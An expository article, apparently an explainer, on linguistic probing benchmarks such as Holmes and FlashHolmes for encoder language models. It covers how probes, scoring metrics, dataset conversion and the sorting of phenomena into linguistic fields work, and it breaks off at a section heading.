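# Linguistic Probing Benchmarks for Encoder Models

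## Encoders, representations and probes

A linguistic probing benchmark is a set of tests that measure how much information about language a language model's internal vectors contain. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in large amounts of text. The tester freezes the model, feeds it sentences with known labels (such as which words are nouns, or whether the sentence contains a negation), and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict those labels from the vectors alone. The probe's score on new examples is the measurement. The main example for English is Holmes, which has 208 such tests in five fields of linguistics. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) introduced it and ran it on 59 models. They also introduced FlashHolmes, a smaller version that needs about 3% of the computation.

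### From a sentence to vectors

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer in turn recomputes that vector.

BERT, Google's 2018 model that made this kind of network standard, is the easiest to follow. The smaller of the two versions that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT* has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. A token's starting vector depends mainly on the token and its position. Each layer then applies self-attention, which computes a set of weights for each token over all the tokens in the input and mixes their vectors in those proportions. The layer then passes each mixture through a small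 network. By the last layer, a word's vector reflects the whole sentence around it.

Waldis and colleagues use the sentence "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air." as their running example. If every word is a single token, the sentence has 11 tokens including the comma and the full stop, and BERT adds a marker at each end. Each of the 12 layers produces a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 13 tokens, and the resulting 156 vectors are the model's representations. The two occurrences of "the" get different vectors because one comes before "cucumber" and the other before "air".

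BERT is an encoder, meaning that each token's vector depends on the words both before and after it. Because every vector can draw on the whole sentence, predicting a word from its context would be trivial unless the word were hidden. Devlin and colleagues therefore picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict the originals. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the mask symbol never appears after training, and a model that had only made predictions at mask symbols would be badly prepared for ordinary text. ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, masks 30% of tokens. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024) cites evidence that the original rate was too low.

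Masked-word training does not teach grammar explicitly, but it rewards grammatical information. If the hidden word is "cucumber" in a sentence about something being hurled, with "the" before the gap and "was" after it, the best guesses are singular nouns for things a person could hurl. A model that predicts well must have this kind of information in its vectors in some form. Probing is a way to find out which kinds of information the vectors contain.

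A decoder, such as GPT-2 or Llama, instead learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Each token's vector depends only on that token and those to its left, so the vector for "cucumber" is a function of "And then, the cucumber" and contains no information about the hurling. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) warns that a word early in a sentence has less context available in a decoder, so a lower score there does not establish that the model is less sensitive to context unless the tester has also controlled for the word's position. In a third design, used by Google's T5, an encoder processes the input and a decoder draws on the result. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, traces this design to the original Transformer, the architecture behind all of these models.

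### A probe for one word

To test whether BERT's vectors carry part-of-speech information, a tester takes sentences in which annotators have tagged every word, runs them through BERT, and stores each word's last-layer vector with its tag. The tag for "cucumber" is NN (singular noun). BERT's parameters stay fixed during the test, because otherwise the score would partly reflect what BERT learned from the tags.

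Write $h$ for the vector of "cucumber". For every tag $k$ the probe has a list of weights $w_k$, as long as $h$, and one extra number $b_k$, and it computes a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The tag with the highest score is the probe's answer. Training runs through the tagged words and shifts the $w_k$ and $b_k$ a little each time so that the correct tag's score rises relative to the others. With 50 tags such a probe has 768 × 50 + 50 = 38,450 adjustable numbers, against 110 million in BERT. It is linear, so it can only succeed if flat boundaries in the 768-dimensional space come close to separating the tags. That limit is deliberate: a more powerful classifier could work out the answer for itself from faint cues.

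The last step is to run the probe on words held out from training. If it tags them well, the vectors contain information about parts of speech in a form that a linear classifier can use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the model. A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be in a form that this probe cannot use.

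A probe can be a regressor instead of a classifier. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that the probed property need not be categorical, and when it is a number, the probe outputs one value instead of a score per label.

### Five fields, one sentence

Waldis and colleagues sort linguistic phenomena into five fields and give an example of each with the cucumber sentence.

| Field | What it covers | Example phenomenon | Label |
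|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | the structure of words | subject-verb agreement | "was hurled": correct; "were hurled": wrong |
| Syntax | the structure of sentences | part of speech | "cucumber": singular noun |
| Semantics | the meaning of words | semantic roles | "into the air": direction |
| Reasoning | words in logical deduction, and related matters such as negation and speculation | negation | no negation |
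| Discourse | the context within a text, such as its rhetorical structure | node type in a rhetorical tree | satellite |

The morphology example is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one place, one acceptable and one not. A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event, such as the one acting, the thing acted on or the destination. The discourse label comes from a rhetorical tree, which joins the stretches of a text into a hierarchy. In each join, the stretch that carries the main point is the nucleus, and a stretch that supports it is a satellite. Whether a stretch is a satellite depends on its neighbours, so labelling it requires information from further away than tagging "cucumber" does.

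Waldis and colleagues also use a coarser division, taken from earlier work on language and thought. They class morphology and syntax as formal phenomena, which concern grammatical rules and statistical patterns, and semantics, reasoning and discourse as functional phenomena, which concern what people do with language.

### Two ways to score a probe

Holmes has two task scores, macro F1 for probes that choose a label and Pearson correlation for probes that predict a number.

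Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure of a probe when one label is much more common than the others. If 10 of 100 test sentences contain a negation, a probe that finds 6 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the other 90 sentences has an accuracy of 92%. A probe that always answers "no negation" gets 90%.

F1 scores each label separately. Count the true positives (TP, cases where the probe gave the label and was right), the false positives (FP, where it gave the label and was wrong) and the false negatives (FN, where it should have given the label and did not). Then

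$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The first probe's F1 is 12 / (12 + 4 + 4) = 0.60 for "negation" and 172 / (172 + 4 + 4) = 0.96 for "no negation". Macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, here 0.78. The useless probe gets 0 for "negation" and 0.95 for "no negation", which averages to 0.47. The two probes differ by 31 points in macro F1 but only 2 points in accuracy. The drawback of macro F1 is that a very rare label counts as much as a common one, so in a task with dozens of tags, a handful of rare ones can lower the score a lot.

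Pearson correlation measures how well predicted numbers rise and fall with the true ones. With true values $y_i$, predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and their averages $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{\hat{y}}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}}.$$

Suppose the label is the number of words between two phrases. Four test items have true values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the probe predicts 3, 3, 5 and 5. The numerator is 8, the denominator is √20 × √4, or about 8.94, and $r$ is 0.89. The maximum is 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth give values around 0. Adding 10 to every prediction makes every answer badly wrong but leaves $r$ at 0.89, because the score measures how well the predictions follow the pattern of the true values and does not detect a constant error.

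### Competence and performance

Papers on these benchmarks often describe what they measure as linguistic competence. The term comes from Chomsky (1965), who distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, the use of language in concrete situations. The standard illustration is a sentence like "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died." English grammar permits it, but almost nobody can follow it. The usual explanation is that the sentence overloads readers' working memory, though their knowledge of grammar is intact.

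Waldis and colleagues apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They treat a model's written answers to instructions as its performance and its representations as evidence of its competence. The distinction is useful in practice because wrong answers are hard to interpret. If a chat model gives a wrong reply when asked whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical, it may have no grasp of agreement, it may have failed to follow the instruction, or it may have replied in a form the grader could not parse. Millière notes that even a yes-or-no answer requires knowing what "grammatical" means as well as knowing the grammar. A probe avoids these problems because it uses no instruction and no written reply. Prompting was also never much of an option for encoders like BERT, which are not built to write replies.

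Evidence supports the worry about prompts. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models' explicit judgements about sentences were worse than the probabilities the same models assigned to text. They conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. Waldis and colleagues tested 40 decoders on 22 datasets from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs, once with prompts and once with probes. The two rankings of the models were almost uncorrelated (0.05), and most of the prompted results were worse than random guessing, so the prompts failed as a test of grammar.

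This is a good argument against prompting, but it isn't enough to justify probing. Hu and Levy instead check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence of a pair, which requires no probe. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of minimal pairs, places the three methods on a scale, with prompting as a measure of performance at one end, probabilities in the middle, and probing as a direct measure of competence at the other. "Direct" is too strong, because a probe is a second system with its own training data, and the information it recovers may play no part in the model's own predictions.

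Some linguists also doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that people's failures on nested sentences count as performance errors because more time and memory would help, and that there is no reason to expect the same of current models. Millière is more open to the idea, and suggests that the closest parallel is a model that can represent some feature but has a competing internal process that sometimes overrides it. Neither position undermines the benchmarks much as long as "competence" means only the linguistic information that a simple probe can recover from a frozen model, which is what they measure.

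### Why a benchmark

Probing is older than BERT. Belinkov dates the first studies to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors because scores on practical tasks showed too little about what the vectors contained. Hundreds of studies followed, but their results are very hard to combine. Waldis and colleagues reviewed 274 of them, covering 289 tasks and 161 models. Only three models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks, and part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, had been used to test 23% of the models. Someone who wanted to know whether one encoder carries more discourse information than another would usually have found that no study had tested both, or that two studies had done so with different data and probes.

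A benchmark fixes the datasets and the probe and varies only the model. It also covers several fields, so it gives a profile of each model across them, which a study of one phenomenon cannot do.

Such a profile is useful to many people because encoders, which are small and fast, are still widely used for search, text classification and detecting names in text. In late 2024, Warner and colleagues found that over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, were encoders for retrieval. Builders normally test a new encoder on practical tasks such as those in GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding problems, after fine-tuning it, which means training all its parameters further on labelled examples of each task. The score therefore reflects both what the encoder had already learned and what the extra training added. The best GLUE scores are also already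 close to the maximum.

In *Give it Space!*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained four small encoders that differ in how they handle word order. One is a new design that keeps position in a separate part of each vector. On GLUE the new design averaged 0.78 and the other three 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. On MTEB, a set of tasks for text embeddings, it scored 0.46 against 0.47, 0.46 and 0.43. These scores give no reason to prefer it. On FlashHolmes it improved the probing results for 42 of 65 phenomena, which is the paper's main evidence that the design produces better linguistic representations. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the new model's vectors have 768 numbers and the others' have 720, and longer vectors may give a probe more information to use.

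A profile of probing scores by linguistic field can also help someone choose among existing encoders. An encoder that will pick out company names in contracts needs good information about individual words, while one that will judge whether paragraphs are in a sensible order needs good information about discourse. The profile is a quick way to narrow the candidates before fine-tuning several of them, but it is only a first filter. Belinkov cites work by Tamkin and colleagues in which the features that probed well were not the ones that mattered when the model was fine-tuned on the same task. Researchers who shrink models may also use these benchmarks, and *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes FlashHolmes as suited to comparing small models, large models and quantized versions, which store their parameters at lower precision to save memory.

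## Choosing the phenomena and sorting them into fields

A benchmark's profile of a model depends on which phenomena the benchmark includes and how it groups them. Holmes collects tests that other researchers had already made and often keeps their original groupings, so the history of those tests explains much about the benchmark's contents and structure.

### From ten tasks to 36 phenomena

In 2018 Conneau and colleagues published ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole sentence. Two tasks test surface properties, namely how many words the sentence has and which word from a fixed list it contains. Three are syntactic. The probe must detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, predict the depth of the parse tree (the tree of nested phrases that make up the sentence), or name the phrases at the top of that tree. Conneau and colleagues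 classed the other five as semantic: the tense of the main clause, the number (singular or plural) of its subject, the number of its object, whether a word is replaced with one that does not fit, and whether the order of two joined clauses is reversed.

With one vector per sentence, a tester cannot isolate what the model has encoded about a single word such as "cucumber". Edge probing, which Tenney and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests specific words and phrases instead. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two marked spans in it, and a label. For part of speech, the span is a single word. For a grammatical dependency, there are two spans, such as "into" and "air", with a label meaning "object of the preposition". For a semantic role, the spans might be the verb "hurled" and the phrase "into the air", with the label "direction". The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans,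 so any information it gets about the rest of the sentence must come through the encoder. Eight kinds of annotation fit this format: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles, semantic proto-roles, relations between nouns, and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). This lets a tester compare syntax and semantics without changing the probe.

Edge probing gave strong results for syntax and weak results for semantics, and Chen and Gao (2022) name that line of work as part of their motivation for *CURRICULUM*. Their benchmark covers 36 phenomena in eight categories: lexical, syntactic, semantic, logical, analytical, commonsense, comprehension, and a "special" group for spatial, temporal, defeasible and counterfactual reasoning. They looked for public English datasets that each target a specific skill, and excluded anything that needs specialist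 knowledge, such as medicine.

Curriculum uses natural language inference instead of probes. In this task, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, the premise "The cucumber was hurled into the air" contradicts the hypothesis "The cucumber was not hurled". Chen and Gao converted all 36 datasets into this format. They then tested models already fine-tuned on large inference datasets on each phenomenon, first without further training and then after a little extra training on that phenomenon.

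Phenomena are easy to add to an inference benchmark, because almost anything that affects a sentence's meaning also affects what follows from it. Inference is less suited to testing grammar. Only four of the 36 phenomena are syntactic and none is morphological, since "the cucumber were hurled" entails whatever the correct version does. The format also brings back the problem that probing was meant to avoid, because a model may fail either because it lacks the linguistic information or because it is bad at inference. It may also succeed for the wrong reason. Chen and Gao found that, on some phenomena, models may rely heavily on accidental cues in the hypothesis, without needing the premise.

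Chen and Gao also measured how hard each dataset is, and their figures are a warning about categories in general. For each text they compare the probabilities that two fine-tuned models give to the correct label. One model learned to guess the labels from empty strings, and its probability is $p_0$. The other learned from the texts themselves, and its probability is $p_1$. The text's score is

$$\log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

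Suppose there are three labels, $p_0$ is 1/3 and $p_1$ is 0.9. The text is then worth 1.43 bits. If $p_1$ is 0.1, the value is −1.74 bits, because reading the text made the guess worse. The average is 1.13 bits for negation, which is among the easiest of the 36 datasets, and −1.57 bits for monotonicity, which is among the hardest. Monotonicity is the pattern by which "every dog barks" entails "every poodle barks". Chen and Gao classify both as "logical".

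### The survey behind Holmes

To count what others had probed, Waldis and colleagues first searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023, mostly from the main conferences on language processing and their workshops. They selected papers with "probe" or "probing" in the title, at least ten times in the main text, or in the abstract and at least five times in the main text. They read through the 493 candidates, dropped those that used the word in another sense, such as one on probing hash tables, and added important early studies that used the term "diagnostic classifiers" instead. The final set had 274 studies, 90 of them from 2022, the peak year.

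Coverage in these studies was thin and centred on BERT. Researchers had run 72% of the tasks on BERT, but only 42% on RoBERTa, a retrained version from 2019. Papers that proposed new probing methods, which other researchers then use, had the narrowest coverage, with 24 of the 161 models and 36 of the 289 tasks.

Not all of the 289 tasks are probing tasks in the sense used here. About 74% of the studies trained classifiers on representations, while 20% had the model fill in gaps in sentences and a few examined attention patterns. Some of the surveyed tasks therefore had to be reformatted for Holmes.

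A later review, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), found much the same concentration. It covers 337 articles on syntax in language models, published up to July 2025, and 30% of their results concern BERT, or 58% with BERT's variants included. Only 42 of the articles used a benchmark; 29 of those used BLiMP and one used Holmes.

### What went into Holmes

Chen and Gao had explicit criteria for including a dataset. Waldis and colleagues describe their selection for Holmes more loosely. They started with established resources, then added less used ones, and then added phenomena that researchers had rarely probed, such as negation and word complexity. Holmes also includes the older suites, with Conneau's ten tasks and the eight kinds of annotation from edge probing. Altogether, 33 earlier works supplied the data, the phenomena or both.

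The paper's text gives 208 datasets and 66 phenomena, but its appendix tables, which list the datasets by phenomenon, add up to 212 datasets and 64 phenomena.

| Field | Datasets (text) | Datasets (tables) | Phenomena (tables) | Largest phenomenon (tables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | 26 | 4 | determiner-noun and subject-verb agreement, 10 each |
| Syntax | 75 | 74 | 19 | argument structure, 20 |
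| Semantics | 67 | 66 | 25 | semantic proto-roles, 20 |
| Reasoning | 19 | 18 | 9 | negation, 8 |
| Discourse | 28 | 28 | 7 | rhetorical structure, 14 |
| Total | 208 | 212 | 64 | |

The missing reasoning dataset is probably "encyclopedic composition", which Waldis and colleagues describe in the appendix but leave out of the table. The seven extra morphology datasets have no obvious explanation and matter more, because 26 is over a third more than 19. Lequeu and colleagues, who used FlashHolmes to test their new encoder design, counted 65 phenomena. FlashHolmes omits 18 datasets whose sources require a licence, which may have left one phenomenon with no data, or Lequeu and colleagues may have counted differently. Anyone who reports a field average from Holmes should state how many datasets it includes. The rest of this section uses the table counts because only the table breaks the fields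 down.

**Morphology** has four phenomena. Three are kinds of agreement, and they account for 23 of the 26 datasets: between subject and verb ("a sketch of lights does not appear"), between determiner and noun ("that grocery store", not "that grocery stores"), and between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent ("Katherine" with "herself"). The fourth, irregular forms such as "hid" against "hidden", has the other three datasets. Waldis and colleagues define morphology as the structure of words, but no dataset in the field tests how "unhappiness" is put together, or what "-er" does in "teacher" and in "taller". Part of the reason is that English has little inflection to test. The other part is that all 26 datasets come from two collections of minimal pairs, BLiMP and the similar but smaller Zorro. A good morphology score on Holmes shows little more than that a probe can tell from the model's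 vectors whether words agree.

**Syntax** also draws heavily on BLiMP and Zorro, which supply about three quarters of its datasets. Argument structure concerns which participants a verb allows, so that cashiers can be "disliked" but not "flirted". Island effects limit which part of a sentence can move to the front in a question. For example, "Which bikes is John fixing?" works but "Which is John fixing bikes?" does not. Filler-gap, binding, control and raising, and ellipsis make up most of the rest of this group. Besides the minimal pairs, the field includes the labelling tasks from edge probing (parts of speech, phrases and dependencies) and several of Conneau's tasks. Across all fields, 88 of the 208 datasets in the text's count (42%) come from BLiMP or Zorro.

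**Semantics** is the most varied field. It includes named entities, metaphor, sentiment, word sense, word complexity, the animacy and gender of subjects and objects, and whether a statement is factual or generic. Nearly a third of its datasets cover one phenomenon, semantic proto-roles. For these, annotators answer separate questions about a participant, such as whether it exists as a physical object, instead of giving it a single label such as "agent". Holmes has a separate dataset for each property, so proto-roles have 20 datasets while semantic role labelling has one.

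**Reasoning** has eight datasets on negation, three on speculation ("just about every PC can be upgraded") and seven on small inferences that use everyday knowledge, such as whether an airplane is bigger than a pen.

**Discourse** draws 22 of its 28 datasets from two sources of annotation. Fourteen use rhetorical trees, with the same seven tasks for each of two corpora. The tasks include predicting whether a span is nucleus or satellite, how deep it sits in the tree, how many children it has, and how far apart two spans are. Another eight datasets use the Penn Discourse Treebank, in which annotators marked the relations between neighbouring stretches of text, with or without an explicit connective such as "because". Waldis and colleagues mistakenly label these eight "discourse representation theory", the name of an unrelated theory in formal semantics. The other six datasets cover coreference,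 bridging (a link such as the one between "a house" and "the door"), connectives and the order of sentences.

### Where the sorting breaks down

Where a source study had already categorised a phenomenon, Waldis and colleagues kept its category. Their example is tense. Conneau and colleagues called it semantic, and Holmes does too, because the probe has to identify when the event happens. Waldis and colleagues add that tense could count as syntax if the task were to spot a wrong form given a specific tense. There is also a case for morphology, because English marks tense on the verb, and a probe could get most answers right from "was" alone. The field therefore depends on the task, and the same linguistic feature can be used in tasks from several fields.

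Keeping the source's category lets anyone trace the decision, but it also brings several incompatible schemes into one benchmark, and Waldis and colleagues did not do it consistently. Conneau's surface group had no counterpart among the five fields, so they put its two tasks in different fields. They also put subject and object number, which Conneau and colleagues called semantic, under syntax. The table below compares Holmes's choices with those of other researchers.

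| Phenomenon | Field in Holmes | Category elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | syntax | surface (Conneau) |
| Word content | semantics | surface (Conneau) |
| Subject and object number | syntax | semantic (Conneau) |
| Negation | reasoning | syntax (Graichen and colleagues); logical (Chen and Gao) |
| Negative polarity items | semantics in the table, syntax in the text | syntax (Graichen and colleagues) |
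| Coreference | discourse | syntax (Graichen and colleagues); semantic (Chen and Gao) |
| Agreement | morphology | syntax (Graichen and colleagues) |

Sentence length and readability are the clearest misfits. Waldis and colleagues computed readability with the Flesch score, a formula from 1948:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

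The cucumber sentence has 9 words and 12 syllables, so its readability score is 206.8 − 9.1 − 112.8 = 84.9, which counts as easy. Shuffling the words into nonsense changes neither the score nor the length, so neither measures sentence structure, which is what syntax is supposed to mean in Holmes. Word content has the same problem under semantics. A probe can report that "You mean Alice" contains the word "Alice" by identifying the word, without any information about its meaning.

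Negative polarity items are harder to place. These are words such as "ever" and "any" that need a negative or similar context. For example, "Nobody would ever complain" is fine, but "Everybody would ever complain" is not. Whether a context is suitable depends partly on its meaning, which is a reason to class these items under semantics. But the negative word also has to be in the right position, which is a reason to class them under syntax. "The man nobody liked would ever complain" is wrong because "nobody" is inside the relative clause. Waldis and colleagues classify polarity items inconsistently in their appendix, where the text lists them under syntax but the table lists the four polarity-item datasets under semantics.

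Negation is the case with the largest consequences. Most of its eight datasets ask whether a text contains a negation, whether a span is the negating word or the part it negates, or whether a given negation belongs to a given span. These are good questions that earlier benchmarks had mostly ignored, but they don't test deduction. In most sentences, a probe can answer the first one by detecting "not", "never" or "no". Negation and speculation, which has similar questions, make up 11 of the 18 reasoning datasets. A model's "reasoning" score on Holmes therefore largely measures how well it finds cue words and what they apply to, and readers who expect something like logical inference from the name will misread it.

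Graichen and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with the terms used in the 337 articles and merging them into 11 categories of syntactic phenomena. They count agreement, parts of speech, and negation and polarity items all as syntax. They note that Waldis and colleagues classified negation and polarity items very differently, and give this as an example of how studies disagree even on what "syntactic knowledge" means, which makes results hard to compare. Their own scheme defines syntax broadly, as one would expect in a review of syntax. Holmes divides the same material among five fields, so it had to separate syntax from the other four, which a review of syntax alone did not need to do.

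Morphology and reasoning are the two smallest fields in Holmes, and their scores depend most on where the field boundaries lie. If Holmes adopted Graichen's view of agreement, morphology would shrink from 26 datasets to the three on irregular forms. If it also moved negation to syntax, reasoning would fall from 18 datasets to 10. By contrast, removing sentence length and readability from syntax would leave 72 datasets and hardly change the field's average. For morphology and reasoning, the phenomenon-level results are therefore safer to use than the field scores.

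## Turning linguistic data into probing datasets

The source material for Holmes came in many forms, including annotated trees, sentence pairs and multiple-choice questions. Waldis and colleagues converted it to one format so that they could run the same kind of probe on all of it. Each instance has a label and an input, which is a text, a pair of texts, a span or a pair of spans. Some instances also have a context, which for spans is the surrounding text.

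| Input | Example | Context | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "Craig explored that grocery stores." | none | unacceptable |
| Text pair | a question with "important", and the same question with "unimportant" | none | antonym replacement |
| Span | "cucumber" | the cucumber sentence | singular noun |
| Span pair | "hurled" and "into the air" | the cucumber sentence | direction |

Holmes keeps a source's original training, development and test split if it has one. Otherwise, it uses 70% of the instances for training, 10% for development (choosing the best version of the probe) and 20% for testing.

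### Treebanks become labelled spans

A treebank is a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked the grammatical structure. OntoNotes, the largest treebank in Holmes, also has annotations for names, semantic roles and coreference. The conversion follows edge probing, so one annotated sentence produces many instances. For example, a sentence containing "the cucumber" and "into the air" gives one part-of-speech instance per word, plus instances for its phrases, with "the cucumber" labeled "noun phrase" and "into the air" labeled "prepositional phrase".

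This conversion barely changes the labels, so a probe's score partly measures agreement with a particular annotation scheme. For example, Waldis and colleagues take dependencies from the English Web Treebank, which uses the Universal Dependencies scheme. Their illustration, however, labels the pair "into" and "air" as *pobj* (object of a preposition), which comes from an older scheme. In Universal Dependencies, "air" is the head of the phrase and "into" is a marker attached to it. Both analyses are reasonable, and an encoder's vectors may fit one better than the other.

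Yes-or-no tasks also need negative examples. Coreference annotators mark only expressions that refer to the same thing, so whoever builds the dataset has to find pairs that don't. The task is easy if those pairs are random nouns from opposite ends of a text, and much harder if they are a pronoun and the wrong one of two nearby names.

### Minimal pairs become single sentences

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) supplies the largest block of Holmes datasets. A linguist wrote a template for each of 67 contrasts, or paradigms, and a script filled it with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, annotated with the features needed to keep the sentences grammatical. Each paradigm has 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one.

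Waldis and colleagues split each BLiMP minimal pair into two separately labeled instances. "Craig explored that grocery store" is labeled "acceptable", and the version with "stores" is labeled "unacceptable". BLiMP has only a test split, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) notes, so the 70/10/20 rule applies. The 1,000 pairs in a paradigm become 2,000 sentences, with 1,400 for training the probe, 200 for development and 400 for testing. The encoder produces vectors for each sentence, Holmes averages them, and the probe classifies the sentence as acceptable or unacceptable.

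Warstadt and colleagues designed the pairs for comparing the probabilities of the two sentences, but a probe has to judge each sentence alone, with one threshold for all of them. Suppose a method gives the acceptable and unacceptable sentences of one pair scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and those of another pair 0.4 and 0.2. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold classifies all four sentences correctly, because the unacceptable sentence of the first pair scores higher than the acceptable sentence of the second.

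The human evidence for BLiMP's labels also comes from comparisons. Twenty speakers of American English chose the better sentence in five pairs from each paradigm, and never judged a sentence alone. Their majority choice agreed with BLiMP on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual choices agreed 88.6% of the time. Many readers would probably accept "No boy knew at most six guys" if they had not seen "fewer than six guys" beside it. The script also produces odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Both sentences in a pair share the oddness, so it cancels out in a comparison, but it adds noise when a probe judges a single sentence.

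Zorro goes through the same conversion. *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024) reports 23 tests with 2,000 pairs each, though Waldis and colleagues count 21. Zorro's creators picked words by hand, using only those that BabyBERTa, a small model, stores as a single token. They also balanced word frequencies across BabyBERTa's three training corpora, as *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) describes. These precautions do not fully carry over to encoders with other vocabularies and training data.

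### Fill-in questions become true and false statements

*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) contains eight tasks that need some everyday reasoning. In most of them the model fills a gap by choosing among two to five words. One question is "A chicken ___ has horns", with the options "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always". Holmes puts each option into the gap, which gives one correct statement, with "never", and four incorrect ones. The probe then classifies each statement separately as correct or incorrect.

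The original task was to choose which of several words best fit the same sentence. After the conversion, the probe has to reject "A chicken rarely has horns" without being given the better answer.

Three of the seven examples that Waldis and colleagues print for these datasets are mislabeled. They mark as correct that a 21-year-old is older than a 35-year-old, that the last of three people aged 23, 38 and 31 is the oldest, and that a ferry and a floatplane are both boats. The right answers in the original questions are "younger", "second" and "vehicle". The mistakes may be confined to the printed examples, but with this many errors, anyone using these datasets should check some labels first.

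### Rhetorical trees become seven tasks

The rhetorical structure datasets draw seven kinds of label from one tree. For example, the text "The cucumber was soft, so Ann threw it away, although she was hungry" has three clauses. The third is a concession to the second, so the second is the nucleus and the third its satellite. Together they form a larger span, and the first clause is a satellite of that span because it gives the reason.

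| Span | Type | Depth | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole text | (root) | 0 | 2 |
| "The cucumber was soft" | satellite | 1 | 0 |
| "so Ann threw it away, although she was hungry" | nucleus | 1 | 2 |
| "so Ann threw it away" | nucleus | 2 | 0 |
| "although she was hungry" | satellite | 2 | 0 |

Three of the tasks take one span as input, and their labels are in the last three columns of the table. The other four take two spans. Distance is the number of edges between the spans in the tree, which is 2 for the last two clauses and 3 for the first and last. Relation is the specific link between the spans, which is "concession" for the last two clauses. Relation group is a coarser version of relation. For example, "conclusion" belongs to the group "evaluation". The last label is whether the two spans follow each other. One of the two corpora that Holmes uses consists of newspaper articles,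 and the other consists of texts that students annotated in class.

Some of these labels are partly predictable without analyzing the text's structure. A single clause usually has no children and a long span usually has some, so a probe that can estimate length from the vector can partly solve the "children" task. Spans far apart in the text also tend to be far apart in the tree. "Although" at the start of a span is strong evidence for a satellite, but readers also rely partly on that cue.

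### Words that give the label away

The two sentences in each BLiMP pair have the same length, so a probe cannot use length to tell them apart. But Warstadt and colleagues chose their controls for comparing sentence probabilities, which involves no training on the labels. A trained probe can still learn which words occur only in the unacceptable sentences.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Giveaway |
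|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. | "broken" |
| Polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | "ever" |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | "at most" |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | none |

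Holmes makes a separate dataset for each paradigm. If the other pairs in a paradigm follow the same pattern as the example, "ever" appears in every unacceptable sentence and in no acceptable one. The probe could then score perfectly by detecting that word, even if the encoder represents nothing about where "ever" can go.

Agreement is different, and a short argument shows why. Suppose the probe received only the average of fixed word vectors, one per word, with no influence from context. Because the probe is linear, its score for a sentence of a given length is a sum of contributions from the words. Let "that" and "those" contribute $a$ and $b$, and "store" and "stores" contribute $c$ and $d$. To be right on all four combinations, the probe needs

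$$a + c > t,\quad b + d > t,\quad a + d < t,\quad b + c < t$$

for some threshold $t$. The first two conditions add up to $a+b+c+d > 2t$, and the last two to $a+b+c+d < 2t$, which is a contradiction. A linear probe can therefore solve a balanced agreement dataset only if the encoder has already combined information from the two words. So a high score on agreement is better evidence about the encoder than a high score on polarity items.

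Holmes provides a way to check this, because its models include two versions of GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. If GloVe does well on a dataset, a probe can probably predict many of the labels from word identity. The random-label test that Waldis and colleagues use to check their probes does not detect this problem, because "ever" predicts the true labels but not random ones.

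### Training and test sentences from one template

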